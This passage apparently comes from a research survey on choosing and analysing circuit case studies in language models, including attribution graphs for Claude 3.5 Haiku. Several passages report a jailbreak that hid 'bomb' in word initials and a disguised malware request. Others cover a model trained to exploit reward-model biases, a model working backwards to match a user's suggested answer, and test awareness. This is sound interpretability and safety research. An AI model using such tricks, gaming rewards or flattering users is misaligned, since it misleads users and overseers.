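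The templates also differ in where they put the noun that determines the verb. In "The teachers the parent", it is the last word, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the senators prompt, the noun is near the beginning, and attention heads have to carry the information forward. This difference might account for much of the gap between the groups. If so, the model needs a different mechanism because the task is different, even though a linguist would call both agreement.

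Wu and colleagues hoped that the sparse models trained by Gao and colleagues might use one compact circuit for all templates, but found no good evidence of this. On the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark, circuits for different templates overlapped by an average of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the dense model closest to it in ability.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

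Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and the template fixed and changed only how common the words were. In their main task, copying, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and should produce the target. Induction heads do this kind of copying, and the rule is the same for rare and common words.

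One study sorted words into four frequency bands and added a mixed condition that sampled words by how often they occur in the training data. It extracted circuits three times per condition for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, drawing new words each time, for a total of 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output.

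In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37, but circuits from repeated searches on the same band overlapped almost as little, at 0.39. Only about a quarter of the edges in that model's circuits turned up in all three searches, so a researcher who ran one search per band would have mistaken noise for specialisation. The small difference that remained between bands was too consistent to be chance.

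The next step was to find out whether this difference affects what the circuits do. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. If those extra edges are specialised, they should help on their own band and not on the others. The measure was

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own band.

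In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency was lowest, at 81%, in the smallest model, which was poor at the task. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

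Another test was to swap the model's internal state at the final word between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. This shows that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words. However, the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may have nearly finished finding the answer, so the earlier steps could still differ.

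A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a real one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and, according to a separate ablation test, used different components for each. In these models, repeated circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of about zero. This makes it much less likely that the method can't detect separate mechanisms.

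The copying circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, whole circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of prompts right on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger, with more edges. They may be right, but the common-word circuits still don't fully explain how the model copies rare words.

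### Why the two results don't conflict

*Demystifying Variance* reports that a task has many circuits and takes this as evidence that the model uses many procedures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports many circuits but attributes them to one procedure. The two studies changed different things and compared the circuits in different ways.

| Study | What changed | How the researchers compared circuits | Result |
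|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The sentence template | Overlap, plus one pair of prompts tested for transfer | Two groups of templates with almost no overlap |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | How common the words are | Overlap and transfer | Low overlap in larger models, but 81–97% transfer |
| Rai and colleagues | Complexity, syntax or subject matter | Overlap and transfer | 43 of 136 pairs transfer both ways |

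Both studies examined subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a smaller replication with a single template. Circuits from different noun-frequency bands overlapped by 0.69, compared with 0.71 for repeated searches on the same band, and transfer efficiency was 99%. Wu and colleagues used many templates and found that the circuits differed between them. The model can therefore use one mechanism for both rare and common nouns in a fixed sentence pattern but other mechanisms when the pattern changes.

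Noise in the search is also a poor explanation for the differences between template groups in GPT-2 small, because circuits within each group were similar while circuits from different groups shared almost nothing. In the copying study, by contrast, circuits from the same band overlapped hardly more than circuits from different bands.

The studies reach different conclusions about what low overlap shows, and the copying study's argument is stronger. It found low overlap without separate mechanisms, so low overlap alone can't establish that templates use them. The variants that Rai and colleagues tested support this. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, so overlap could not distinguish them. But their transfer tests make it likely that some templates do use different mechanisms, because in seven pairs neither circuit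 explained the other variant. Running a full set of transfer tests on the agreement templates would show whether the same is true of the two groups.

### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

A circuit may cover every prompt in a dataset and still reveal little about the task if the model needs the same components for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, IOI and school science questions.

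For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. By this measure, circuits were consistent. The median share of a prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was 89% with one scoring method and 78% with another.

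To test specificity, they removed circuits and compared the damage:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

If removing the addition circuit cost 60 points on addition and removing the other five circuits cost an average of 58, the gap would be 2. The actual gaps averaged 0.7 points with the first scoring method and 5.4 with the second. Removing the circuit for another task usually did about as much harm as removing the task's own. (A gap near zero is less informative if both removals reduce accuracy to chance, because neither can then do any more damage.)

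Most of the overlap came from MLP layers. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Even components that belonged to only one task's circuit were rarely specific to that task. Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Li and Subramani got nearly the opposite results when they built circuits from individual MLP neurons. Specificity gaps rose to 29 and 27 points, except on IOI, where removing the neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy. But a typical prompt's circuit shared only about 4% of its neurons with the task's circuit. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neuron circuits. Components are therefore too coarse to pick out one task, while neurons vary so much between prompts that a list of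 them hardly describes the task.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) seems to report the opposite. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 contrast pairs per task. The arithmetic tasks included working out "2 * 1 + 3" in digits and in words. The language tasks included subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun. Some tasks fell in between, such as spelling out a sum without solving it, or saying which part of a sum to calculate first.

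Circuits resembled each other mainly when their tasks needed the same ability. Sums in digits and sums in words had similar circuits despite their different vocabularies, but solving a sum used a different circuit from spelling out the same sum. Language circuits didn't support arithmetic, even when the language task was to work out the structure of a phrase, which resembles deciding which part of a sum comes first. The main experiments scored only the first token of the answer, which weakens the comparison between solving and spelling out. To spell out "2 * 1 + 3", the model needed only to turn the first digit into "two", which is much simpler than spelling out the whole sum.

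The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and checked whether another task suffered. Kisako and colleagues kept only one task's circuit working and checked whether it could do another task. Suppose every task needs MLP layer M, addition also needs head A, and agreement also needs head B. The addition circuit is M and A, and the agreement circuit is M and B. Removing either circuit removes M, so both tasks fail. With only M and B, the model can't add, because A is missing. The circuits therefore look unspecific on the first test and separate on the second.

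The mixed-task experiment fits this account. The addition and entity-binding circuits shared many edges, but neither could do the other's task. Kisako and colleagues also compared edges, while Li and Subramani compared components. Two tasks can use the same components connected in different ways.

### What a claim about a circuit covers

These results limit what a researcher can infer from a single dataset. A circuit found on one template explains the model's behaviour on prompts from that template. Extending the claim to the whole task assumes that the model uses the same mechanism on other templates, which needs to be tested. Extending it to ordinary text requires an even stronger assumption.

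Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as all the prompts that use the same circuit. The boundary between tasks would then depend on the model, and researchers would have to discover it instead of assuming it. This would help someone predict where an intervention will work. Two sets of prompts would have to count as using the same circuit when the circuit found on each also explains the model's behaviour on the other. Requiring the same edges wouldn't work, since repeated searches on one kind of prompt return different edges. The definition also doesn't settle how a model handles agreement as people understand it. The answer may be that the model uses three mechanisms, and a researcher can report that.

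An endless supply of templates does not necessarily rule out a complete explanation, since every general claim covers more cases than anyone can test. The agreement templates fell into only two groups, which suggests that a model may have far fewer mechanisms than there are ways to phrase a task. A researcher could first hold out some templates, then check whether the circuits found on the others explain the model's behaviour on them. Success would support a claim about templates of that kind, but not about every possible sentence.

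### Checks before claiming "the circuit for X"

It's best to start with several templates that differ in structure. The position of the answer in the prompt should vary, and so should the distance between the end of the prompt and the words that determine the answer. Changing only the names or objects is a much weaker test.

The researcher should then find a circuit for each template separately, test it on every other template, and compare its performance there with that of the template's own circuit. If the circuits transfer both ways, pooling the prompts is reasonable. If they don't, the study should treat the groups separately or limit its claim to one of them. Clustering prompts by their edge scores can suggest groups the researcher hadn't considered, and transfer tests can then show whether those groups matter.

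Two scoring choices can distort these comparisons. The first is averaging faithfulness scores across prompts. Suppose the full model's effect is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.3. The separate scores are 0.9 and 3.0, which average 1.95, although the circuit's effect was never off by more than 0.4. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the effects before dividing, which gives 3.9/4.1, or 0.95. The second is keeping all of a component's outgoing connections when the search selected only some of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of their shared edges by up to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

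Repeating the search on fresh prompts shows how much of the circuit is stable. Three runs are a reasonable minimum, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them filters out much of the noise. This can take a lot of GPU time; the copying study used about 736 hours. A second search method is also worth trying. In the specificity study, the choice of method affected the list of components more than the choice of task did. Two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods gave circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

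Natural sentences need a separate test, because the comparisons of templates and word frequencies described here all used generated prompts. For agreement, a researcher could search a corpus for sentences containing "is" or "are", cut each one off before the verb, and make a second version by switching the subject between singular and plural. The researcher should then run the template circuit on these sentences unchanged and compare it with a circuit found on the natural sentences. This is easier if the circuit lists connections between components without tying them to word positions, because the positions in a template won't match those in ordinary sentences. The textbook account of induction falls short on web text, which suggests that a circuit that passes on templates may still fail on natural sentences.

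The last check compares the circuit for behaviour X with circuits for other tasks, ideally one for a related task and one for something quite different. Removing each circuit in turn shows whether X depends more on its own circuit than on the others. Keeping only one circuit at a time shows whether another circuit could produce X just as well. If removing any of the circuits ruins X, but only the circuit for X can reproduce it, the parts it shares with the others probably serve many tasks, and the explanation of X should concentrate on the connections that the others lack.

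## Choosing cases in large models

Patching, automatic circuit searches and transfer tests all need a dataset, so the researcher has to define the behaviour before looking inside the model. An attribution graph, like the one Goodfire made for the greater-than task, needs only one prompt. It shows how features influenced each other and the output. Anthropic published two papers about the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

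With this method, much of the screening happens after the analysis has begun. A researcher can enter almost any short prompt, without choosing a template, a contrast pair or a wrong answer in advance, and drop the case if the graph is unreadable. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, someone with practice can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually see the overall picture within one to two hours, although checking it takes longer. But the method requires a readable replacement for part of the model. Training one is expensive, so in practice the choice of model often depends on whether a replacement already exists.

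### Building a graph for one prompt

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The answer is the same either way, so the output alone can't show which happened.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of the transcoder's features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Only around a hundred features are active at each token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

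The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues put their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model in place of its MLP layers, and the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or found very easy.)

The researchers therefore add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layers on the prompt under study. Each error node supplies the difference, so the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

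The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. The graph can then show what information an attention head moved between words, but not why the head attended to those words. Fixing the patterns, along with the normalisation steps, makes the direct effects between features simple to calculate:

effect of feature A on feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B.

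The weight between two features covers every direct route from one to the other through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, its effect on "say Austin" is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If all the other effects on "say Austin" add up to 3, the total input is 5, and "Texas" supplies 40% of it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm then prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings, this typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten but reduces the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

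In the grouped graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and the shortcut.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated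 the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce "Sacramento".

The intervention technique holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Effects before that layer are bound to match the graph, so that agreement is uninformative. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look stronger. In their broader tests, the graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but were much worse for effects many layers later.

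### Contrast pairs after the graph

The Oakland prompt is in effect half of a contrast pair. A researcher using attribution graphs can start with a single prompt, but a second prompt is often the best way to test a hypothesis drawn from the first graph.

It also helps to separate the features that explain the model's particular answer from the rest of the graph. In a graph for a sum, many features indicate only that the text is mathematical or that a number should come next. Lindsey and colleagues call these features "boring" because they are essential but don't explain which number the model gives. A contrast pair would cancel most of them, since both prompts need a number. With a single prompt, the researcher has to judge which features to set aside.

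Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives an example of using nearby prompts as controls. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the square root of 27 with "I don't know!" when told it was a preschool student, but answered correctly when told it was a graduate student. The graph for the preschool prompt included a feature for problems that are hard to solve. This feature was also active with the graduate persona, so it couldn't cause the refusal alone. With the preschool persona, the model did answer a question about the square root of 25. The feature was inactive on that prompt, and activating it made a refusal more likely. Three variations on one prompt were enough to suggest that the feature and the persona together cause the refusal, though Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

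### How often the method succeeded

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. They describe the published cases as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They also call the cases a biased sample shaped by the limitations of their tools, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

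The quarter is a success rate among prompts that the researchers thought worth trying. It doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they could explain, and the rate might be lower for users' queries, many of which are longer and less tidy. The figure is still unusually useful, because most case studies don't report how many candidates failed. Keeping a record of rejected candidates is even more important with this method, because trying a prompt takes so little time that a researcher can easily discard dozens and forget them.

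In the study of rhyming poems, the model was given a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and the line ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention at any other position had no effect on the last word.

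"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planning features in about half of the poems investigated. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features, and the graphs can't distinguish these explanations. In a separate test on 25 random poems, activating features for a chosen word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. This rate measures how often the activated features can control the ending, so it doesn't tell us how often the model plans unaided.

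The poem shows why it can help to start without a hypothesis. A researcher who had built a dataset to study improvisation would probably have measured activity at the last word and missed the activity at the line break. The poem also suggests that researchers could combine this method with older ones by finding an unexpected mechanism on one prompt and then building a dataset to measure how common it is.

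### Prompts on which the method fails

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists six situations in which attribution graphs gave little insight. The alternatives in the last column follow from the reasons for failure.

| Kind of case | Why the graph is uninformative | What to choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning spread over sentences** | Each graph explains one output token, and it may be unclear which token matters | A response that depends on one identifiable word |
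| **Prompt longer than about 100 tokens** | The software had not been scaled further, and the graphs become more complicated | A shortened prompt that still produces the behaviour |
| **Many internal steps** | The trace loses information at each step | A question that needs two or three steps |
| **Obscure names or disguised text** | The transcoder may lack the features, so error nodes dominate | Familiar names and plain wording |
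| **Something the model failed to do** | The graph shows only active features | A pair of prompts, one of which produces the missing behaviour |
| **An answer copied from the prompt** | The graph shows an edge from the word to its copy and little else | Patching, which can trace how attention found the word |

The advice in the last row is largely the opposite of the advice for earlier methods. IOI and the docstring task were easy to study by patching because they involve copying, and attention heads do most of that. Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so these tasks are poor choices for them. Ameisen and colleagues tried a sentence in which "Aunt Sally" appears early and "Aunt" appears again at the end. The graph showed that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text, but it didn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". They call this "a kind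 of regression", since a researcher could have found that match in a two-layer model in 2021.

Multiple-choice questions fail for the same reason. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, and the graph linked this answer to features on the tokens after "B" in the list of options. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark a correct option, and interventions showed that these were important, but they still had to guess how attention used them. A case is therefore better suited to an attribution graph if the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, although this was a drawback for patching.

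Disguised text can make a behaviour hard to trace. In one example, the model refused a prompt that asked for malicious software in a scrambled mixture of capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The share of influence that comes from error nodes is worth checking before anyone spends time labelling features.

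The fifth row matters because many safety questions are about why a model didn't refuse. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word and began to comply before refusing. The graph showed separate pathways contributing the letters, with no sign that the model had combined them into a concept before writing the word. But it couldn't show why the model didn't refuse as soon as it had written the word.

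The researchers compared the trick prompt with a direct request, which the model refused at once. In the direct request, features for making a bomb led to features for harmful requests. In the trick prompt, features for bombs were active, but features for making one weren't active until the model had restated the request. When the researchers activated one of these missing features earlier, the model could refuse immediately. The trick prompt's graph couldn't show on its own why the model didn't refuse at once, but comparing it with the graph for the refused prompt gave the researchers something to test.

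### A trace of one run

In the joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds other pairs of numbers. Researchers have to study many related prompts together to find the general procedure.

Even a simple task such as addition can take a lot of work to analyse in a large model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, while another computes that the last digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. Researchers first labelled the features by relying on example texts and made many mistakes. For instance, they mistook a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They then recorded each feature's activity on all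 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to learn what it does in general.

A task whose inputs a researcher can list in full is a good choice for a first graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their labels are less precise in areas such as refusal, where nobody can list every input.

The same feature was also active in ordinary text, just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the model's answer to 1998. Here a researcher could start with one artificial prompt and follow a feature into natural text, without guessing in advance that citations involve addition. The study did not explain how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

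Comparing graphs from different prompts can make mechanisms look more different than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they treated as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Transcoders can also split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Grouping features by hand helps, but it is laborious and depends on the researcher's judgement.

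The joint review also suggests why graphs for addition showed separate cases, whereas other researchers had found a helix. Training a transcoder preserves information but not its arrangement, so it can break up geometric structure. Researchers studying the general procedure should look at the model's own activations across many inputs as well as at graphs. Lindsey and colleagues also report that error nodes are often so common that they block the trace altogether.

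A narrow explanation can still be useful if the claim is equally narrow. In one case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model reads a description of a pregnant patient and suggests what to ask next. The graph links the patient's symptoms to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and links preeclampsia to another of its symptoms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical discussion of this case, argues that such a graph can justify "local" trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of patient. Even local trust requires evidence from more than one prompt, because it covers many patients. Anthropic's researchers chose textbook symptoms with an obvious candidate diagnosis, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

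### The same circuit in plain neurons

The Dallas example also gave other researchers a specific result to replicate. By August 2025, several groups had built their own software for attribution graphs, and users of one public website had generated more than 7,000 graphs. Researchers found both the route through Texas and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. According to the joint review, behaviours in such small models tend to be less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

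In January 2026, Arora and colleagues replicated the case without a transcoder, using the individual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Since neurons are already part of the model, there was no replacement to train and no reconstruction error in the MLP layers. They gave each neuron the score

activation × rate at which the output measure changes with that activation.

With a contrast pair, the first term would be the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. Without one, the method compares the neuron with zero. On subject-verb agreement, the researchers found that small sets of neurons gave faithful circuits even without pairs, so the method can be used on text that has no natural partner. (They still scored those circuits by comparing the right verb form with the wrong one.)

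For the Dallas question, the automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched those in the Anthropic study. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, for the concept of a state, did not change the top answer.

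To test one of the findings beyond a single prompt, the team also wrote 50 similar questions. Adjusting one "say a capital" neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is better evidence of a reusable step than the original graph.

Finding the same intermediate steps in a different model, with different units, makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the transcoder. The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the researchers knew the original groups when they selected 23 of the 257 neurons. The interventions are more convincing than the sorting. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method holds attention patterns fixed too, so switching to neurons doesn't make copying tasks any more suitable.

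### Defining a behaviour in long or sampled outputs

Many behaviours of current models develop over hundreds of words of written reasoning. Unlike in one-token tasks, the model may do something different each time it runs, so a researcher has to decide what counts as the behaviour before looking for a token to explain.

In a 2026 post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues introduced nine tasks for testing ways of analysing written reasoning. In one of them, the researcher gets the beginning of a response by Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and must predict whether its reasoning will end within the next 100 tokens. Labelling each example by what happened in the original response could have been unreliable. If the model stops reasoning within 100 tokens of a certain point in 60% of runs, two people who each labelled that point from a separate run would disagree 48% of the time.

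They solved this by generating 50 continuations from the same point. They labelled the point "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of them, and "no" if it continued for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded points that met neither condition. With this rule, a point with a 60% chance of stopping soon would almost never receive a "yes".

The strict threshold makes the labels repeatable, but it also removes every case in which the model could go either way. That is acceptable for explaining how the model reaches an outcome it produces consistently. Explaining why it produces one outcome rather than another requires the discarded cases, measured by the proportion of runs that produce each outcome instead of a yes-or-no label.

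Ivanova and colleagues set four requirements for a good task. It should have a reliable right answer, be unsolved by existing methods, be solvable in principle, and have no shortcuts. They wanted tasks for developing new methods, so the second requirement matters less to a researcher who only wants to explain a behaviour. Ruling out shortcuts matters as much for circuits as for prediction. For example, longer stretches of reasoning are more likely to be near their end, so a method could succeed by measuring length. The researchers therefore balanced the two labels within each band of 500 tokens and for each question.

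Their results also suggest a quick check with simple classifiers before tracing a circuit. Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case more than 90% of the time on maths puzzles, even when their training examples contained no mathematics. GPT-5.2, reading only the text, did worse than chance, partly because it nearly always predicted that the reasoning was about to end. The activations therefore contain usable information about stopping. But a classifier that only counted words was among the best methods across the seven main tasks. A researcher who finds a circuit for "deciding to stop" should first rule out that it merely detects words that often appear near the end, just as a one-layer model helps to rule out word statistics in a shorter task.

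None of this traces a circuit, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To get from a label to a graph, the researcher needs a point in the text where one token commits the model to the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found such a point in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score responses during training. One bias favoured advice to call the emergency services whenever the topic was law. When asked about law schools, the model listed some and then changed the subject. Of 50 continuations from that point, 42% mentioned calling 911 and 56% encouraged the user to vote, which another bias favoured.

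The researchers built a graph for the first word after the list and found features that represent reward-model biases. When they suppressed these features and generated 50 new continuations, the two rates fell to 6% and 0%. The graph explained one token, but they measured the rates over whole continuations, so they tested the behaviour they cared about. They had the advantage of knowing what had been planted in the model.

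The same approach can work inside written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate a cosine that it couldn't work out, multiply it by 5, and compare the result with a user's suggested answer of 4. The graph for the number the model wrote as the cosine showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match. The researchers already suspected that the model was working backwards and knew which number to examine, which was easier than finding the decisive step in several pages of unfamiliar reasoning. The graph didn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

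Another option is to use larger units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes graphs with features for whole turns of a conversation. In one test, the instructions had twelve paragraphs, and each of eight questions called for a particular one. For every question, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the influence than it did for a neutral question. Such a graph can show a researcher where to look in a long context, but not how the model used the paragraph. The instructions were also artificial, with a separate rule in each paragraph, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles overlapping instructions.

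### Behaviour noticed in deployed models

The models that raise the most pressing questions are often the hardest to trace. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) evaluated how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The chat models in its main evaluation lacked open weights or compatible transcoders, so the researchers couldn't build graphs for them. They instead studied three open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no transcoder either, so they analysed its responses using another Qwen model.

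They combined the graphs for individual tokens into one graph per response, then looked for concepts that recurred across 20 responses chosen for being inattentive. They describe the results as showing which concepts recur, not what causes the responses. This caution is appropriate because the Qwen graphs show how one model processes another's words, and a small model may give a similarly inattentive answer for different reasons. Researchers who use a stand-in model can at least test whether it shows the same behaviour on the same prompts and responds in the same way when they change the wording.

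Circuit analysis has therefore only partly reached large models. The detailed graphs discussed here come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, and from open models with up to 8 billion parameters. These graphs mostly explain one word at a time on short prompts. Some interventions have gone further, such as the one that reduced test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that result didn't require a circuit.

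Anthropic's researchers think their method can catch some problems in a safety audit, as it did with the planted goal, but they say there is a very significant chance that it would miss the computation that matters. Finding nothing would therefore be only slight evidence that a model is safe. For a case study of a deployed model, a question that a positive finding could answer, such as whether a particular feature contributes to a known failure, is a better choice than an open-ended search for anything wrong.

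## Deciding when a case study is finished and what to report

Circuit analysis has no natural end, because almost every component affects the output a little and a researcher can always trace one more. It helps to decide at the start how complete the explanation needs to be, since a study that only has to locate the important parts can stop long before one that has to explain them.

### Levels of completion

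| Level | Evidence it needs | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts located** | Removing the parts damages the behaviour, and the parts alone reproduce it far better than random sets of the same size | These parts matter on these prompts |
| **Roles understood** | For each part, a test that would have failed if the description were wrong | The parts handle information in the way described, on inputs like those tested |
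| **New inputs predicted** | Predictions written down before the test, including some of mistakes | The account holds beyond the prompts that suggested it |
| **Useful change** | An edit guided by the circuit does better than a similar edit chosen without it | The circuit is useful for this purpose |
| **Weights understood** | A description derived from the weights can replace the parts without changing the behaviour | What the parts will do on inputs that nobody has tried |

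A case study need not reach these levels in order. Researchers made a useful change to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting one direction from its activations, without locating a circuit. A complete account of a trivial behaviour may also have no practical use.

Faithfulness scores are the usual evidence that a study has located the right parts, but the wrong circuit can score higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which a circuit outscored a benchmark's known reference circuit even though it reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, which can distort the score. In 96 of 100 selected cases, the researchers reversed the ranking without changing either circuit. Nobody yet knows how to isolate a circuit without this distortion, so a small difference between two faithfulness scores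 is weak evidence that the higher-scoring circuit is better.

A claim about what a component does needs testing on text other than the prompts it came from. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may still fit the IOI prompts that suggested it, but it doesn't describe what the head does in general.

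Correctly predicting a model's mistakes is especially convincing, because an account fitted to its successes could easily miss them. Wang and colleagues predicted such mistakes using added sentences about the recipient. A stricter test would be to have a colleague who has seen only prompts and outputs predict the same new results. If the colleague predicts them equally well, the circuit has not improved the predictions.

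An edit that works doesn't prove the explanation behind it, since many changes to a network can improve a score. *CircuitKIT* therefore compares circuit-guided edits with matched conventional ones, and the circuit-guided edits don't always do better. A study that reports only the circuit-guided edit can't show that finding the circuit was worth the effort.

Few studies of ordinary language models explain behaviour at the level of the weights. Wang and colleagues say that their study of IOI does not. The work on head 10.7 came closer by checking the head's weights against almost the whole vocabulary. Nanda says the most rigorous approach is to replace a model's parameters with handwritten weights. If the model then behaves as before, the explanation is unlikely to have missed a step.

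### When to drop or narrow a project

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks have been less successful than studies of deliberately simple ones. Many reasonable projects will therefore fail, and recognising a failure early saves work.

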